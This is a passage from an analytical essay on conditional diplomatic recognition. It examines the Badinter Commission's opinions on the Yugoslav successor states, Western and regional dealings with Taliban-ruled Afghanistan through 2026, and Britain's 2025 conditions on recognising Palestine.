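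The commission answered on 29 November that Yugoslavia was "in the process of dissolution". Pellet's *The Opinions of the Badinter Arbitration Committee* reprints its reasoning. Four republics had expressed a wish for independence. The main federal bodies no longer represented all the republics, as a federation's institutions must. Neither the federal nor the republican authorities could enforce the ceasefires they had signed, in a war that had killed thousands.

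If Yugoslavia still existed, a foreign government that recognised Croatia would be helping to take territory from a state that had not agreed to give it up. The commission's finding that Yugoslavia was dissolving meant that no parent state had a better claim to Croatia than Croatia did, and that Serbia could not simply keep Yugoslavia's embassies, foreign property and UN seat.

Two further opinions in January dealt with borders and with the Serbs in Croatia and Bosnia. The commission decided that the boundaries between republics would become international frontiers, which the new states could change only by agreement. It relied on *uti possidetis*, a principle dating from Latin American independence, under which new states inherit existing administrative boundaries. The Serbs therefore had no right to detach territory from either republic. They were entitled to minority rights and, if the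 republics agreed, could perhaps choose Serbian nationality.

Rich finds it difficult to see this as anything but secession. The republics chose to leave, and their departure helped cause the paralysis that the commission cited as evidence of dissolution. Serbia and its allies also contributed by taking over the federal presidency in October. Whoever was to blame, Yugoslavia could hardly have functioned as a federation of six again by late November, so the finding was a reasonable description of the facts. It did not follow that the boundaries between republics had to become international borders, since their governments had drawn them for a single country. Making them international borders was a choice in favour of stability, and it promised Croatia and Bosnia their whole territory before either had reached any agreement with its Serbs.

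The choice also excluded Kosovo, because it was a province of Serbia and not a republic. About 90% of its population was Albanian. After a referendum with 87% turnout and almost unanimous support for independence, its Albanian leaders also applied for recognition and promised to meet all the guidelines, but only Albania recognised Kosovo.

### What the Commission advised and what the Community did

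Serbia and Montenegro did not want to be recognised as new states, because they regarded themselves as states already and hoped to continue Yugoslavia. The other four republics applied for recognition.

| Republic | Commission's finding, 11 January 1992 | What was missing | What the Community did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slovenia | Met the conditions | Nothing | Recognised it on 15 January 1992 |
| Croatia | Met the conditions, with one reservation | Parts of the "special status" for minorities | Recognised it on 15 January 1992, after its president promised to accept the missing provisions |
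| Bosnia and Herzegovina | Its people's will to form an independent state was not fully established | Possibly a referendum of all citizens, under international supervision | Announced recognition on 6 April 1992, with effect from the next day, after a referendum that Serbs boycotted |
| Macedonia | Met the conditions | Nothing | Withheld recognition on 15 January 1992; several members established relations in December 1993 |

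Germany announced on 17 December, the day after the ministers adopted their timetable, that it would recognise Croatia and Slovenia whatever the commission decided. Pellet dates the recognition to 23 December, the last day for applications, while Rich dates it to 19 December. Croatia therefore knew, before the judges had examined its application, that the Community's largest member would recognise it. Germany delayed diplomatic relations until 15 January to keep formally in step with the other members. Pellet argues that the other members had little choice but to follow Germany, because they had just agreed at Maastricht to build a common foreign policy, and that the judges might have been wiser to refuse the task.

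The second departure from the procedure concerned Croatia's minority law, passed on 4 December. The commission concluded that the law left out some of the special-status provisions. President Franjo Tudjman then wrote to Badinter accepting those provisions in principle. Rich thinks the letter made up for the omission, but Craven's *The European Community Arbitration Commission on Yugoslavia* (1996) counts Croatia as a case in which the Community acted against the commission's findings. Pellet thinks the commission was too strict, since he could barely see where the law fell short. But the commission had asked Croatia to change the law, and on 15 January the Community had only a promise that Croatia would change it.

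Macedonia amended its constitution on 6 January to state that it had no territorial claims on its neighbours, and its foreign minister promised to refrain from hostile propaganda. The commission said that the name "Macedonia" could not imply a claim on anyone's territory. Greece still objected, and the Community needed its agreement for a joint decision. On 2 May the Community offered recognition under any name acceptable to all sides. President Kiro Gligorov replied the next day that no people would allow others to call its identity into question in this way. By late June the Community was insisting on a name that did not include the word "Macedonia".

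Macedonia was thus like the regime in the formal models that makes a concession and then faces another demand. Other governments could conclude that meeting the Community's written conditions did not guarantee recognition, and from Croatia's case that recognition was possible without fully meeting them.

Greece eventually got Macedonia to take a different name. The country joined the UN in April 1993 as "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia" and became North Macedonia in 2019. By then most states had recognised it, many of them simply as Macedonia. But Greece could still block its entry into NATO and the EU, and a NATO invitation was part of what Macedonia gained from the final deal.

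### The Federal Republic of Yugoslavia

Serbia and Montenegro proclaimed the Federal Republic of Yugoslavia on 27 April 1992 and claimed that it continued the old state. They could cite Russia as a precedent, since other governments had just accepted it as the continuation of the Soviet Union. But ten other former Soviet republics had supported Russia's claim to the UN seat, while the other former Yugoslav republics opposed Belgrade's claim.

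In July the commission found that the old Yugoslavia had ceased to exist, and that the Federal Republic was a new state with no automatic right to the old state's seats or property. It advised that recognition should depend on whether the Federal Republic met the 1991 guidelines. The Community cited this advice when it refused to treat the Federal Republic as the sole successor. In September the UN barred the Federal Republic from taking part in the General Assembly and told it to apply for membership.

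Belgrade complained that governments were treating advisory opinions as judgments. Craven agrees that the opinions shaped how states handled succession, and credits them with giving a legal rationale to decisions that would otherwise have looked incoherent. The Community followed the commission's advice closely when it suited all the members, but gave it much less weight where Germany or Greece had a strong interest.

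EU members began to recognise the Federal Republic in 1996, most of them in April, a few months after the Dayton agreement ended the war in Bosnia. They did not first require self-government for Kosovo, even though the guidelines called for minority guarantees and Serbia had abolished most of the province's autonomy. War broke out in Kosovo two years later. The Federal Republic gave up its claim to the old UN seat only in 2000, after Slobodan Milošević had lost power, and then joined as a new member.

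Belgrade wanted the UN seat it was denied. But the UN also imposed severe economic sanctions between 1992 and 1995, and NATO bombed the Bosnian Serbs in 1995. It is hard to find any concession that Milošević made specifically for recognition or UN membership.

### Minority rights on paper and in practice

Caplan credits the conditions with improving minority rights in law and with some strategic value. Croatia's legislation is the best evidence for the legal improvement. Its parliament passed the minority law while the government was campaigning for recognition, and amended it on 8 May 1992, nearly four months after the Community recognised Croatia. So Croatia at least acted on Tudjman's letter. It may have had another incentive, because the UN was due to admit it two weeks after the amendment.

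In July, the Yugoslavia Peace Conference Arbitration Commission reviewed the amended law in its *Observations on Croatian Constitutional Law* (1992). It concluded that the law still fell short of the draft convention in places but satisfied general international law. Croatia had therefore moved some way towards the demand but had not fully met it. Crediting the Community with the change would require knowing what Croatia would have enacted if it had been seeking only trade and aid.

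There was a reasonable case for demanding autonomy. Caplan cites a study by the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr, which found that violence fell after seven of eleven autonomy agreements in communal conflicts between 1945 and 1990. Two of the other four failed because the central government broke its word. But both sides had consented to those agreements, whereas the special status was a promise Croatia made to the Community. Croatian Serb leaders had already proclaimed their own republic, the Krajina, on almost a third of Croatia's territory.

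Croatia's special-status provisions had little effect in the districts they were meant for, because the government did not control them. When it recaptured most of the Krajina in August 1995, some 150,000 to 200,000 Serbs fled, and parliament suspended the provisions the following month. Serbs fell from about 12% of Croatia's population in 1991 to under 5% in 2001. Many Serbs in government-held towns lost jobs or apartments during the war, regardless of their legal rights.

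Even Slovenia, which the commission had approved without reservation, treated some residents badly, although its constitution gave strong guarantees to its small Italian and Hungarian minorities. On 26 February 1992, six weeks after recognition, Slovenian officials removed about 25,000 people from the register of permanent residents, most of them born in other Yugoslav republics. These people lost their legal right to live and work in Slovenia, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Slovenia over this in 2012. The commission had examined the legal position of recognised minorities and could not have detected this in advance. But the Community could have objected with more effect if it had not yet granted recognition.

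### Would the wars have happened anyway?

Critics charge that recognition encouraged the republics to break away, undermined Carrington's talks, intensified the fighting in Croatia and set off the war in Bosnia. Caplan thinks they exaggerate. According to *More than the break-up of Yugoslavia* (Ioannides, 2007), he finds that the wars were largely independent of the Community's policy and that delaying recognition would probably not have prevented them. In his view, the republics sought independence in reaction to Belgrade's attempts to centralise power.

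The dates in Croatia's case support Caplan. The worst fighting came in the autumn of 1991, before any Community state had recognised Croatia, and a lasting ceasefire took hold on 3 January 1992, after Germany had decided to recognise it but before the Community had. Recognition can't have caused fighting that preceded it, though the army and the Krajina Serbs may have expected recognition and hurried to take territory first.

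Supporters of recognition could not credit it with the ceasefire either. The UN envoy Cyrus Vance had negotiated the ceasefire together with a plan for peacekeepers, and the army already held much of the land it wanted. Rich reports that Western governments nevertheless began to consider recognising Bosnia to avert similar violence, after recognition and peacekeepers together had calmed the disputed areas of Croatia. In Bosnia the UN force had a headquarters, supplies and some observers, but no mandate to keep the peace.

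### Was leverage thrown away?

Carrington had wanted to withhold recognition until the republics agreed on an overall settlement. After 16 December, Croatia and Slovenia could expect recognition within a month without a settlement. This gave them much less reason to compromise at his conference, and Germany's announcement then left them with very little.

Waiting would have preserved leverage over Croatia, perhaps enough to get the missing provisions into law before 15 January, but it would have done much less to end the war. Serbia was the main obstacle to Carrington's plan in the autumn of 1991. It rejected the plan, which the other republics were broadly willing to accept, and it had no interest in recognition as a new state. If the Community had promised to recognise no republic until all of them agreed, Serbia could have blocked recognition of Croatia indefinitely by refusing to sign.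 Germany and others also argued that delay rewarded the side using force.

The case for waiting therefore depends on what Milošević would have accepted by around the summer of 1992. If he was holding out for borders that included the Serb areas of Croatia and Bosnia, more time would have achieved little, but if the burden of the war was bringing him closer to Carrington's terms, the Community gave up too early. He agreed to the peacekeeping plan in January, which is some evidence that he could compromise, but that plan left the Krajina under Serb control.

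The United States kept some leverage over the former Soviet republics after recognising them. It recognised them all in December 1991 but withheld diplomatic relations from six until it was satisfied with their commitments on security and democracy. The Community could have done something similar with Croatia, for example by making aid, trade or a path to membership depend on how Croatia treated Serbs. Caplan concludes that conditional recognition can play only a limited part in reducing conflict, and that it works better alongside conditions on joining regional organisations. Consistent with this, Croatia adopted a new law on minorities in 2002 while preparing to apply to the EU.

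### Bosnia

The charge that recognition hastened war is most serious in Bosnia, where the war killed about 100,000 people between 1992 and 1995. No ethnic group had a majority there. Muslims were the largest group, and Serbs made up about 31% of the population. In October 1991, Bosnia's parliament passed a resolution on sovereignty that Serb representatives rejected.

The Community gave Bosnia's government a week to choose between seeking independence against the wishes of most Serbs and staying in a Yugoslavia that Serbia would dominate once Croatia and Slovenia had gone. The government applied for recognition. On 9 January 1992, two days before the commission issued its opinion, Bosnian Serb leaders proclaimed their own republic.

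The commission noted that the Serb members of Bosnia's presidency had not supported the application and that Serbs wanted either a common Yugoslav state or their own republic. It suggested a referendum, which was bound to show this disagreement again. Bosnia held the vote on 29 February and 1 March, and Serbs stayed away. Turnout was 63.4%, and over 99% of voters, or about 63% of the electorate, chose independence. The vote showed that a majority wanted independence, but it did not produce the agreement Bosnia needed among its three main communities.

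Ethnic violence followed the referendum. Pellet, writing that month, blamed the vote for the violence but also credited it with restarting talks among the three communities. The talks had not produced a settlement by the start of April, when Serb paramilitaries attacked the town of Bijeljina. The Community announced recognition on 6 April, and the next day a Bosnian Serb assembly declared its own republic independent.

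Recognition may have affected when full-scale war began. The summary of *EC recognition of new states in Yugoslavia* (2009), a chapter in Caplan's book, acknowledges that recognition can worsen violence when the parent state is fighting the new state's emergence. The UN Secretary-General and several diplomats had warned of this danger beforehand. But Bosnian Serb leaders had been building separate institutions since the autumn, and the attack on Bijeljina came before recognition, which suggests that they were prepared to fight over independence whether or not foreign governments accepted it.

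Bosnia might have avoided war if Serb leaders had accepted a loose Bosnian state after talks that continued through the spring without a deadline, or if Muslims and Croats had stayed in what was left of Yugoslavia and Belgrade had treated them acceptably. Delaying recognition would have been better only if at least one of these outcomes was realistic. The sequence of events cannot show whether either was, but given how the war in Croatia had gone, neither looks likely.

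Caplan puts more weight on what governments failed to do alongside recognition, such as threatening to defend the new states. The review *February Books 6) Europe and the Recognition of New States in Yugoslavia* argues more bluntly that the Europeans, by refusing even to hint at force, gave negotiating power to people who were willing to use it. It adds that in 1991 they considered even unarmed monitors in Bosnia too interventionist. A credible threat might have deterred the Bosnian Serbs, but the deterrence would have come mostly from the threat rather than from recognition.

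Recognition gave Bosnia a seat at the UN in May 1992 and a clear legal right to defend itself. But the UN arms embargo imposed on Yugoslavia in September 1991 still applied to Bosnia. Serb forces had inherited much of the federal army's equipment. President Alija Izetbegović was saying publicly that Bosnia could not protect its independence without foreign military aid.

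## Afghanistan: recognition withheld from a regime in full control

Foreign governments have made many demands of the Taliban, the Islamist movement that has ruled Afghanistan since August 2021, but no major Western government has set out exactly what the Taliban would have to do to be recognised. The Yugoslav republics, by contrast, had a written list of conditions, a deadline and a panel of judges. The Taliban also need recognition less than Croatia did, because they control the whole country.

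The Taliban first governed most of Afghanistan from 1996 to 2001. Only Pakistan, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates recognised them then, as Zelin notes in *Looking for Legitimacy*, a survey of Taliban diplomacy. The government they had driven out of Kabul still held part of the north and kept Afghanistan's UN seat. In 1999 the Security Council imposed sanctions to make the Taliban hand over Osama bin Laden, whose al-Qaeda network had bombed two American embassies the year before, but they refused. In 2000 the Taliban banned poppy growing and the next opium harvest collapsed, yet no other government recognised them in return. After al-Qaeda attacked the United States in September 2001, the three governments that had recognised the Taliban broke off relations, and an American-led invasion removed the regime from power.

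### The demands and the Taliban's response

The Taliban retook Kabul on 15 August 2021. Two weeks later the Security Council called for respect for human rights, including women's rights, and for a negotiated settlement that would include other Afghans in government. It also demanded that nobody use Afghan territory to threaten or attack other countries. Western governments soon emphasized secondary schooling for girls and women's freedom to work most.

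| Demand | What the Taliban did |
|---|---|
| Girls' education | Reopened secondary schools only to boys in September 2021; cancelled a promised reopening for girls in March 2022; closed universities to women in December 2022 and medical institutes in December 2024 |
| Women's work and freedom | Barred women from most jobs with aid organisations in December 2022 and with the UN in April 2023; passed a "virtue" law in August 2024 that requires women to cover themselves completely in public |
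| Inclusive government | Appointed an all-male cabinet in September 2021, almost entirely from its own ranks, and has kept its monopoly of power |
| Action against armed groups | Fought the Islamic State's Afghan branch, but hosted al-Qaeda's leader, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Kabul until an American drone killed him in July 2022 |

The restrictions tightened in 2026. Just Security's *A System Working* (2026), by a diplomat of the fallen republic who still serves in Geneva, describes a criminal procedure code issued in January that punishes a man for beating his wife only if he leaves open wounds or broken bones. A code on marital separation issued in May annulled earlier divorces, forcing women back to abusive husbands. The education ban keeps about 2.2 million girls out of secondary school and university, and none of the roughly 120,000 candidates in the 2026 university entrance exams was a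 woman.

Girls' secondary schools came closest to reopening on 23 March 2022. The education ministry had announced the date, donors had discussed paying teachers, and girls were arriving when officials sent them home. The World Bank then held back about $600 million of planned projects, and American officials cancelled talks with the Taliban in Doha. The Taliban did not reverse its decision, and nine months later it closed the universities to women as well. *Five Years of Taliban Diplomacy* (Zelin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the Taliban's foreign minister, Amir Khan Muttaqi, was still calling the closure of girls' schools "temporary", the word the Taliban had used in 1996.

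The Taliban dealt with armed groups as suited its own interests. It had its own reasons to fight the Islamic State's Afghan branch, which wants to overthrow it. Pakistan's main demand was action against the Pakistani Taliban, a separate movement whose attacks made 2025 Pakistan's deadliest year in more than two decades. Modern Diplomacy's *The Taliban at a Crossroads* (2025) reports that Pakistan accuses the government in Kabul of sheltering the group.

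Pakistan, once the Taliban's patron, later used far heavier pressure than a refusal of recognition. It closed the border and fought the Taliban openly, but Zelin finds no significant concession on the Pakistani Taliban by August 2026. The failure of Western demands doesn't show that withholding recognition is an especially weak tool, since the Taliban has also resisted stronger ones.

### Russia's recognition and other states' ambassadors

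Russia's Supreme Court suspended its ban on the Taliban in April 2025, and in July Russia became the first country to recognise the Taliban government. It has since treated Afghanistan as a full member of the Moscow Format, a regional forum of eleven countries, and in May 2026 it signed a military-technical cooperation agreement with Kabul. Russia did not make recognition conditional on the Taliban's treatment of women or ties to al-Qaeda.

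No other state had formally recognised the Taliban by early November 2026, but China, the United Arab Emirates, Uzbekistan and Russia had all accepted its ambassadors, according to IANS's *Taliban admin yet to gain global recognition, except from Russia* (2026). Taliban leaders had received five foreign ambassadors in Kabul:

- China's in September 2023
- Uzbekistan's in November 2024
- the United Arab Emirates' in November 2025
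- Qatar's in December 2025
- Belarus's in November 2026

Other governments keep more distance. IANS's *Diplomatic outreach to Taliban grows, but global recognition remains elusive* (2026) reports that Norway and Nicaragua have appointed ambassadors who live outside Afghanistan, and that the United States and Spain run their Afghan embassies from Doha. India upgraded its technical mission in Kabul to an embassy in October 2025 without recognising the government.

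It is not always clear which of these steps amount to recognition. President Xi Jinping accepted the Taliban ambassador's credentials in January 2024. States normally accept ambassadors only from governments they recognise, but China never announced that it had recognised the Taliban. In his survey, written a few weeks later, Zelin says both that no country had officially recognised the Taliban and that China had.

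### The UN seat

Afghanistan's seat at the United Nations is still held by Naseer Ahmad Faiq, a diplomat of the previous government who took charge of the mission after its ambassador resigned. According to the UN's *Report of the Credentials Committee* (2024), the committee received two letters naming different representatives, one from Faiq's mission dated 3 September and one from the Taliban's foreign ministry dated 10 September. Its nine members, including the United States, Russia and China, agreed without a vote to postpone the matter, which kept Faiq in the seat. The committee has done something similar every year since 2021.

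In August 2026 a UN spokesperson said that no member state had moved to transfer Afghanistan's UN seat. *Afghanistan marks 80 years of UN membership amid ongoing dispute over representation* (Ariana News, 2026) reported in November that the Taliban has repeatedly demanded the seat. On 5 December the old mission was still calling for an inclusive political process (Rahmati, 2026, *Afghanistan’s UN Mission Calls for Inclusive Political Process*).

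Faiq's mission can do little with the seat. Afghanistan lost its vote in the General Assembly in 2024 because the mission could not pay its dues. United Nations records show that the Assembly later let Bolivia and São Tomé and Príncipe vote despite their arrears but refused Afghanistan the same exemption. Rahmati (2026) reports in *Afghanistan Absent From UN General Assembly Podium for Sixth Consecutive Year* that Afghanistan gave no speech in the Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, for the sixth year running.

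### What Zelin's count of meetings measures

Aaron Zelin, a researcher at the Washington Institute for Near East Policy, keeps a database of the meetings with foreign officials that the Taliban announces on its websites and social media accounts. Between 15 August 2021 and 15 August 2026 he counted 3,651 meetings with 103 countries and other entities. The total rose from 387 in the first year to 952 in the third, and was 844 in the fifth. The Taliban met 35 countries for the first time in the first year but only three in the fifth, when there were few it had not already met.

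Iran had the most meetings, with 494, followed by China, Turkey, Qatar and Uzbekistan. India went from two meetings in the first two years combined to 39 in the fifth year. The Western share of meetings fell from about 16% in the first year to 5% in the fifth. Zelin calls this a collapse and attributes it to a deliberate choice by Western governments after the bans on girls' education and women's work.

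Western governments withdrew less than the change in their share of meetings suggests. Applying the percentages to the yearly totals gives roughly 62 Western meetings in the first year and 42 in the fifth, a fall of about a third. The Taliban's other meetings more than doubled, from about 325 to about 800. If Western officials had kept up their first-year pace, their share would still have dropped to about 7%. These figures are rough because Zelin counts each meeting once in some totals and once per participating country in others. But they suggest that the Western share fell mostly because the Taliban met more often with the rest of the world.

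The database also relies on what the Taliban chooses to publicise, so it omits secret talks. It counts a national-day reception the same as the signing of a railway deal. By February 2024, more than a fifth of the countries in the database had met the Taliban only in Doha, many of them by inviting its diplomats to such receptions. A high count does not always indicate friendship. Meetings with Pakistan peaked at 86 in the fourth year, just before open hostilities began between the two governments.

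The count is least reliable as evidence of what foreigners said, because the Taliban writes the accounts of its meetings. Mentions of women in those accounts fell from thirteen in the third year to two in the fourth, and Zelin infers that Western concerns have largely vanished from the diplomatic record. But the Taliban could also have left such concerns out of its announcements. Zelin's earlier survey reports that Norway's ambassador raised women's rights in many meetings, and that the Taliban ignored or evaded the subject. The data does show that the Taliban has regular access to foreign governments, most of which do not recognise it.

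### Getting the benefits one at a time

Those governments have given the Taliban many of the benefits that usually come with recognition. The United Arab Emirates signed a memorandum on $10 billion of investment, and the Dubai ports company DP World agreed to run two border crossings. Kazakhstan committed $500 million to a railway. Work has begun in Afghanistan on a pipeline to carry gas from Turkmenistan to Pakistan and India. Zelin finds that governments made these deals for reasons such as transit, minerals and border security, and attached no conditions about women or terrorism.

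European governments cannot easily deport Afghans whose asylum claims have failed unless officials in Kabul identify and admit them. Germany therefore accredited Taliban-appointed diplomats in 2025, and Belgium issued visas to five Taliban representatives for talks on migration, according to *The Taliban's Foreign Policy*, from Ludovika University of Public Service. About twenty European governments have pressed the EU to open talks on returns.

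In November 2026 the Taliban appointed four more diplomats to Berlin and Bonn. On the same day, *Taliban Appoint Four More Diplomats to Germany* (Rahmati, 2026) reported that the diplomats were seeking visas, and *Germany reportedly approves visas for four new Afghan diplomats* (Ariana News, 2026) reported that Germany had approved the visas. German officials insist that this is technical cooperation, not recognition.

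The Taliban has used consular work as leverage of its own. In July 2024 it announced it would no longer accept passports and other documents issued by embassies still loyal to the old republic, most of them in Europe. This gave Afghans abroad and their host governments a practical reason to want missions that Kabul accepted. Some European countries have since closed the old embassies or let Taliban officials take them over, according to *Afghanistan's Taliban 'Here To Stay' As It Gains De Facto International Acceptance*.

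Each of these arrangements improves the Taliban's position without recognition, so the prospect of recognition is a weaker incentive to comply. But they have not brought in enough money. A memorandum is only a statement of intent, and in 2026 Muttaqi was still asking the United States to reopen its embassy and invest in Afghan mines, dams and roads. He offered nothing in exchange and ruled out any return of American troops.

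### Separate levers

New York University professor Anne Marie Goetz wrote in 2023 that the Taliban wanted a seat at the UN, an end to UN sanctions and the release of Afghanistan's foreign reserves, according to a summary by the NYU School of Professional Studies. Different bodies control these three things, and foreign governments could grant most of them without recognising the Taliban.

Each government decides for itself whether to recognise the Taliban. Russia has done so, which means other governments can no longer deny the Taliban all recognition. American recognition would still count for more than most because courts, banks and lenders might follow it. It would also be the hardest reward to take back if the Taliban reopened schools and then closed them again.

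Zelin regards Afghanistan's UN seat as the last major barrier the Taliban has not passed. He proposes that Washington publish its conditions, so that the Taliban knows what is being asked. It would have to open girls' schools and universities, with UN agencies checking enrolment, let women work for the UN and aid groups, and extradite foreign fighters. But the United States cannot guarantee the seat in return, because the General Assembly makes the final decision. Nor can it ensure that the seat stays withheld. Zelin warns that the present delay could end if Russia pushed for a change and enough of the Credentials Committee's rotating members agreed.

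Credentials have one advantage over recognition, because delegations submit them anew for each session. The Assembly could in principle accept the Taliban's representatives one year and refuse them the next, although governments would be reluctant to reopen the dispute every year.

The case of Myanmar suggests that states can withhold recognition for a long time. In December 2026 the UN General Assembly again let the ambassador of the elected government that the army overthrew in 2021 keep Myanmar's seat. Campaigners welcomed the decision but acknowledged that the seat does not protect civilians from airstrikes, according to Burma Campaign UK's *UNGA Keeps Ambassador Kyaw Moe Tun* (2026).

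**Central bank reserves.** When Kabul fell, Afghanistan's central bank had about $7 billion on deposit in New York, and the United States froze it. In February 2022 the Biden administration set aside half for the benefit of the Afghan people. That September this half went to the Afghan Fund, a new foundation in Geneva whose board has one American representative, one Swiss representative and two Afghan economists. Families of people killed on 11 September 2001 were pursuing the other half in court. The Taliban has lobbied for the money's release, as the law firm Mishcon de Reya notes, and no patron has replaced the money. The reserves are therefore probably the strongest source of financial leverage, but they are hard to use precisely. American officials could release the money in instalments but could not recover what the central bank had spent, and the court claims made it hard to promise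 the whole amount.

The US Treasury can issue licences for transactions that sanctions would otherwise forbid. In February 2022 it issued a broad licence that allowed most ordinary business with Afghan ministries, mainly to keep the economy from collapsing. Zelin would prefer narrow, temporary licences that the Treasury renews only if it sees results. For example, it could let foreign banks resume some dealings with Afghan banks after inspectors confirm that schools are open. Such licences are more useful than recognition in a bargain because the Treasury can let them lapse. But many banks avoid Afghanistan even when the law allows them to do business there, so a licence may have less effect than intended.

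UN sanctions freeze the assets of individual Taliban leaders and ban them from travelling, but a Security Council committee can exempt a particular trip. Its members can therefore grant or refuse a small reward each time a leader wants to travel. The people who decide on girls' schools may not care about this reward, since the Taliban's supreme leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, has not left Kandahar.

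American development banks could offer loans for railways and power lines between Central Asia and Afghanistan, on condition that women get some of the jobs on the Afghan side. Zelin argues that Central Asian governments would welcome an alternative to Chinese and Russian money. But they might choose a lender with fewer conditions, and the Taliban would then get the railways and power lines without having to employ women.

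### What ordinary Afghans have lost

Roughly half of Afghanistan's 45 million people need humanitarian aid. The Week's *Normalising relations with the Taliban in Afghanistan* reports that Iran and Pakistan have forced more than four million Afghans to return in two years, and that the United States has cut its aid. Hunger was getting worse in December 2026, when the Security Council was due to hear from a new UN envoy, according to Rahmati's *UN Security Council to Review Afghanistan Crisis in December* (2026).

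The refusal to recognise the Taliban did not itself cause most of this hardship. Foreign aid had paid for about three quarters of the old republic's public spending, and donors stopped most of it when the republic fell. The freeze on reserves then left banks short of dollars. The economy shrank by about a quarter over 2021 and 2022. Donors and the United States could have restored some of that money without recognising the Taliban, and the UN did fly in cash to pay for aid. Later shocks, such as the mass returns and the 2025 earthquake, had other causes.

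The Taliban is itself responsible for some of the damage. Kanni Wignaraja, a UN assistant secretary-general, called the oppression of women and girls the "primary issue facing Afghanistan's economic future". When the law keeps a woman from her job, her household loses an income regardless of who holds Afghanistan's UN seat.

Financial pressure also falls mainly on people who have no say in Taliban policy. Akhundzada does not face elections, and his government can collect customs duties and taxes while aid agencies feed the hungry. The pressure may therefore hurt the country much more than its rulers, which makes it a poor way to change their minds.

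### Staged engagement or continued refusal

Critics of the present policy point to five years without results. Amiri (2026) argues in *The World Tried to Freeze Out the Taliban. It’s Not Working* that international measures to push the Taliban out are failing. Crisis Group, which researches conflicts, thinks neither side can meet the other's terms. It doesn't expect the Taliban to share power or change its edicts on women enough to meet international standards, and it thinks Western leaders would find it politically impossible to lift sanctions or concede the UN seat without some movement from the Taliban first. It recommends continuing to talk and settling specific issues one by one.

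Zelin proposes a larger bargain in stages. The Taliban would get a first round of relief for reopening schools and sending foreign fighters home, a second for bringing women into institutions, and a third for a verifiable break with al-Qaeda and the Pakistani Taliban. He cites Syria's new government, which changed its conduct and won much wider acceptance. His view of engagement has shifted since 2022, when he wrote for the Washington Institute that Western leaders should cut back their contacts with the Taliban because it was misleading them about al-Qaeda. In 2026 he regrets that Western leaders have almost no regular access to the Taliban officials who set policy.

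The diplomat writing in Just Security argues against treating engagement as a transaction, because doing so tells the Taliban that its human rights record is negotiable. The diplomat credits Afghan civil society and women's rights groups with helping to deny the Taliban the recognition it most wanted. On this view, the refusal has succeeded, because its purpose was to uphold a rule and keep a place for other Afghans, not to get girls back into school.

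Keeping the Taliban out of Afghanistan's UN seat has had practical effects. The Geneva mission submitted Afghanistan's national report to the Human Rights Council's periodic review in 2024, and 70 states responded with 243 recommendations. In June 2025 the UN committee on discrimination against women questioned a delegation of former officials and exiled women's rights leaders. The Taliban did not reply to the committee's invitation. The Taliban also declared in 2025 that it did not accept the authority of the International Criminal Court. That July the court issued arrest warrants for Akhundzada and the chief justice for persecuting women and girls. If the Taliban held Afghanistan's seat, it would be much better placed to formally withdraw the country from the court's treaty.

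Advocates also have reason to fear the harm engagement can do. The UN left Afghan women out of the main sessions of talks in Doha in mid-2024 to get the Taliban to attend. Paying the Taliban to reopen schools would also give them a reason to impose other bans that they could later be paid to lift.

The argument for refusing recognition is weaker when it relies on the Taliban's isolation. The same article claims that the Taliban has not turned territorial control into meaningful recognition anywhere, although Russia recognises it and several governments accept its ambassadors. Denying the Taliban the UN seat has protected the exiled missions, but it has not stopped European governments from negotiating over deportations or protected women inside Afghanistan.

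### An offer nobody has made

No major Western government has offered the Taliban recognition, or even the UN seat, in return for a defined set of acts, so five years without concessions don't prove that the Taliban would never trade its restrictions for recognition. AFP summarizes the Western position in *Five years after return, Afghan Taliban government builds diplomacy* (2026) as many countries wanting human rights reforms before they will *consider* recognition. Even if the Taliban reopened every school, those countries could still object that its government was not inclusive enough.

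At least three explanations fit this record. The Taliban's leaders may regard the restrictions as a religious duty, or as essential to holding the movement together, so no realistic reward would be enough. They may be willing to trade but already get most of what they want from Russia, China and the Gulf. Or they may not believe Western governments would keep their word. *Beyond Deadlock* (2024) lends some support to the last explanation, finding that the Taliban does not trust foreign governments to reward its concessions in any substantial way. It adds that outside threats may strengthen the leaders who oppose any dealings with the West.

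The cancelled reopening of girls' schools in 2022 is the closest thing to a test, and it favours the first explanation. The demand was specific, some officials had already agreed to it, and money was available. The leadership still refused, and did not relent when the World Bank withheld funds. But the money was for teachers and public services, and nobody had promised the Taliban recognition, so the episode shows only that this reward was too small.

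The Taliban does bargain over smaller things. It has released American detainees through talks with US envoys, but has rejected American requests to return to Bagram air base and recover abandoned weapons. It can evidently keep a deal when the concession is quick and does not threaten its rule. Reopening schools would be a continuing concession on a matter its supreme leader has decided personally, so it is much more like the promises that Romania and the Soviet Union failed to keep.

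A serious test would need a published demand, a reward that several governments had agreed to provide, and inspectors whom both sides accepted. According to *UN to Hold Afghanistan Envoys Meeting in Doha on December 6–7* (Rahmati, 2026), the UN planned to bring envoys from about thirty countries to Doha on 6 and 7 December 2026 to discuss Afghanistan's governance. If the envoys made such an offer and the Taliban refused, that would be much better evidence than the past five years have provided that rewards cannot change its policies. Acceptance would prove less at first, because the Taliban could close the schools again once it had the UN seat.

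## Palestine and Syria: recognition as a threat and as a reward

In July 2025 Britain published conditions and a deadline for deciding whether to recognise Palestine, but it addressed the conditions to Israel. No Western government has published conditions and a deadline for a decision on recognising the Taliban.

The Palestinian Authority, under President Mahmoud Abbas, administers parts of the West Bank, which Israel occupies. Its rival Hamas ruled Gaza at the time of the 7 October 2023 Hamas attack on Israel, which started the war in Gaza. According to Chatham House's *International recognition of Palestine provides hope* (2025), 147 states, most of the world's countries, already recognised Palestine before September 2025, but Israel's main Western allies had held out because they wanted statehood to come from a negotiated settlement.

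### Britain's threat to Israel

The UK government's *Statement on the humanitarian crisis in Gaza* (2025), issued on 29 July, committed Britain to recognising Palestine before the UN General Assembly met in September unless Israel took "substantive steps" to end the situation in Gaza and committed itself to a lasting peace. These had to include:

- letting the UN resume humanitarian supplies without delay
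- agreeing to a ceasefire
- making clear that it would not annex any of the West Bank

The statement also included demands that Hamas release its hostages, accept a ceasefire, disarm and stay out of Gaza's government, but it did not make recognition conditional on them.

Israel responded that the announcement "rewards" Hamas, according to Sexton (2025) in *UK to recognize Palestine state unless Israel stops Gaza war*. On 14 August the Israeli finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, presented a plan to build settlements in E1, an open tract of land east of Jerusalem. He said states that tried to recognise Palestine would get "an answer from us on the ground", according to the German broadcaster DW. Israel approved the plan six days later.

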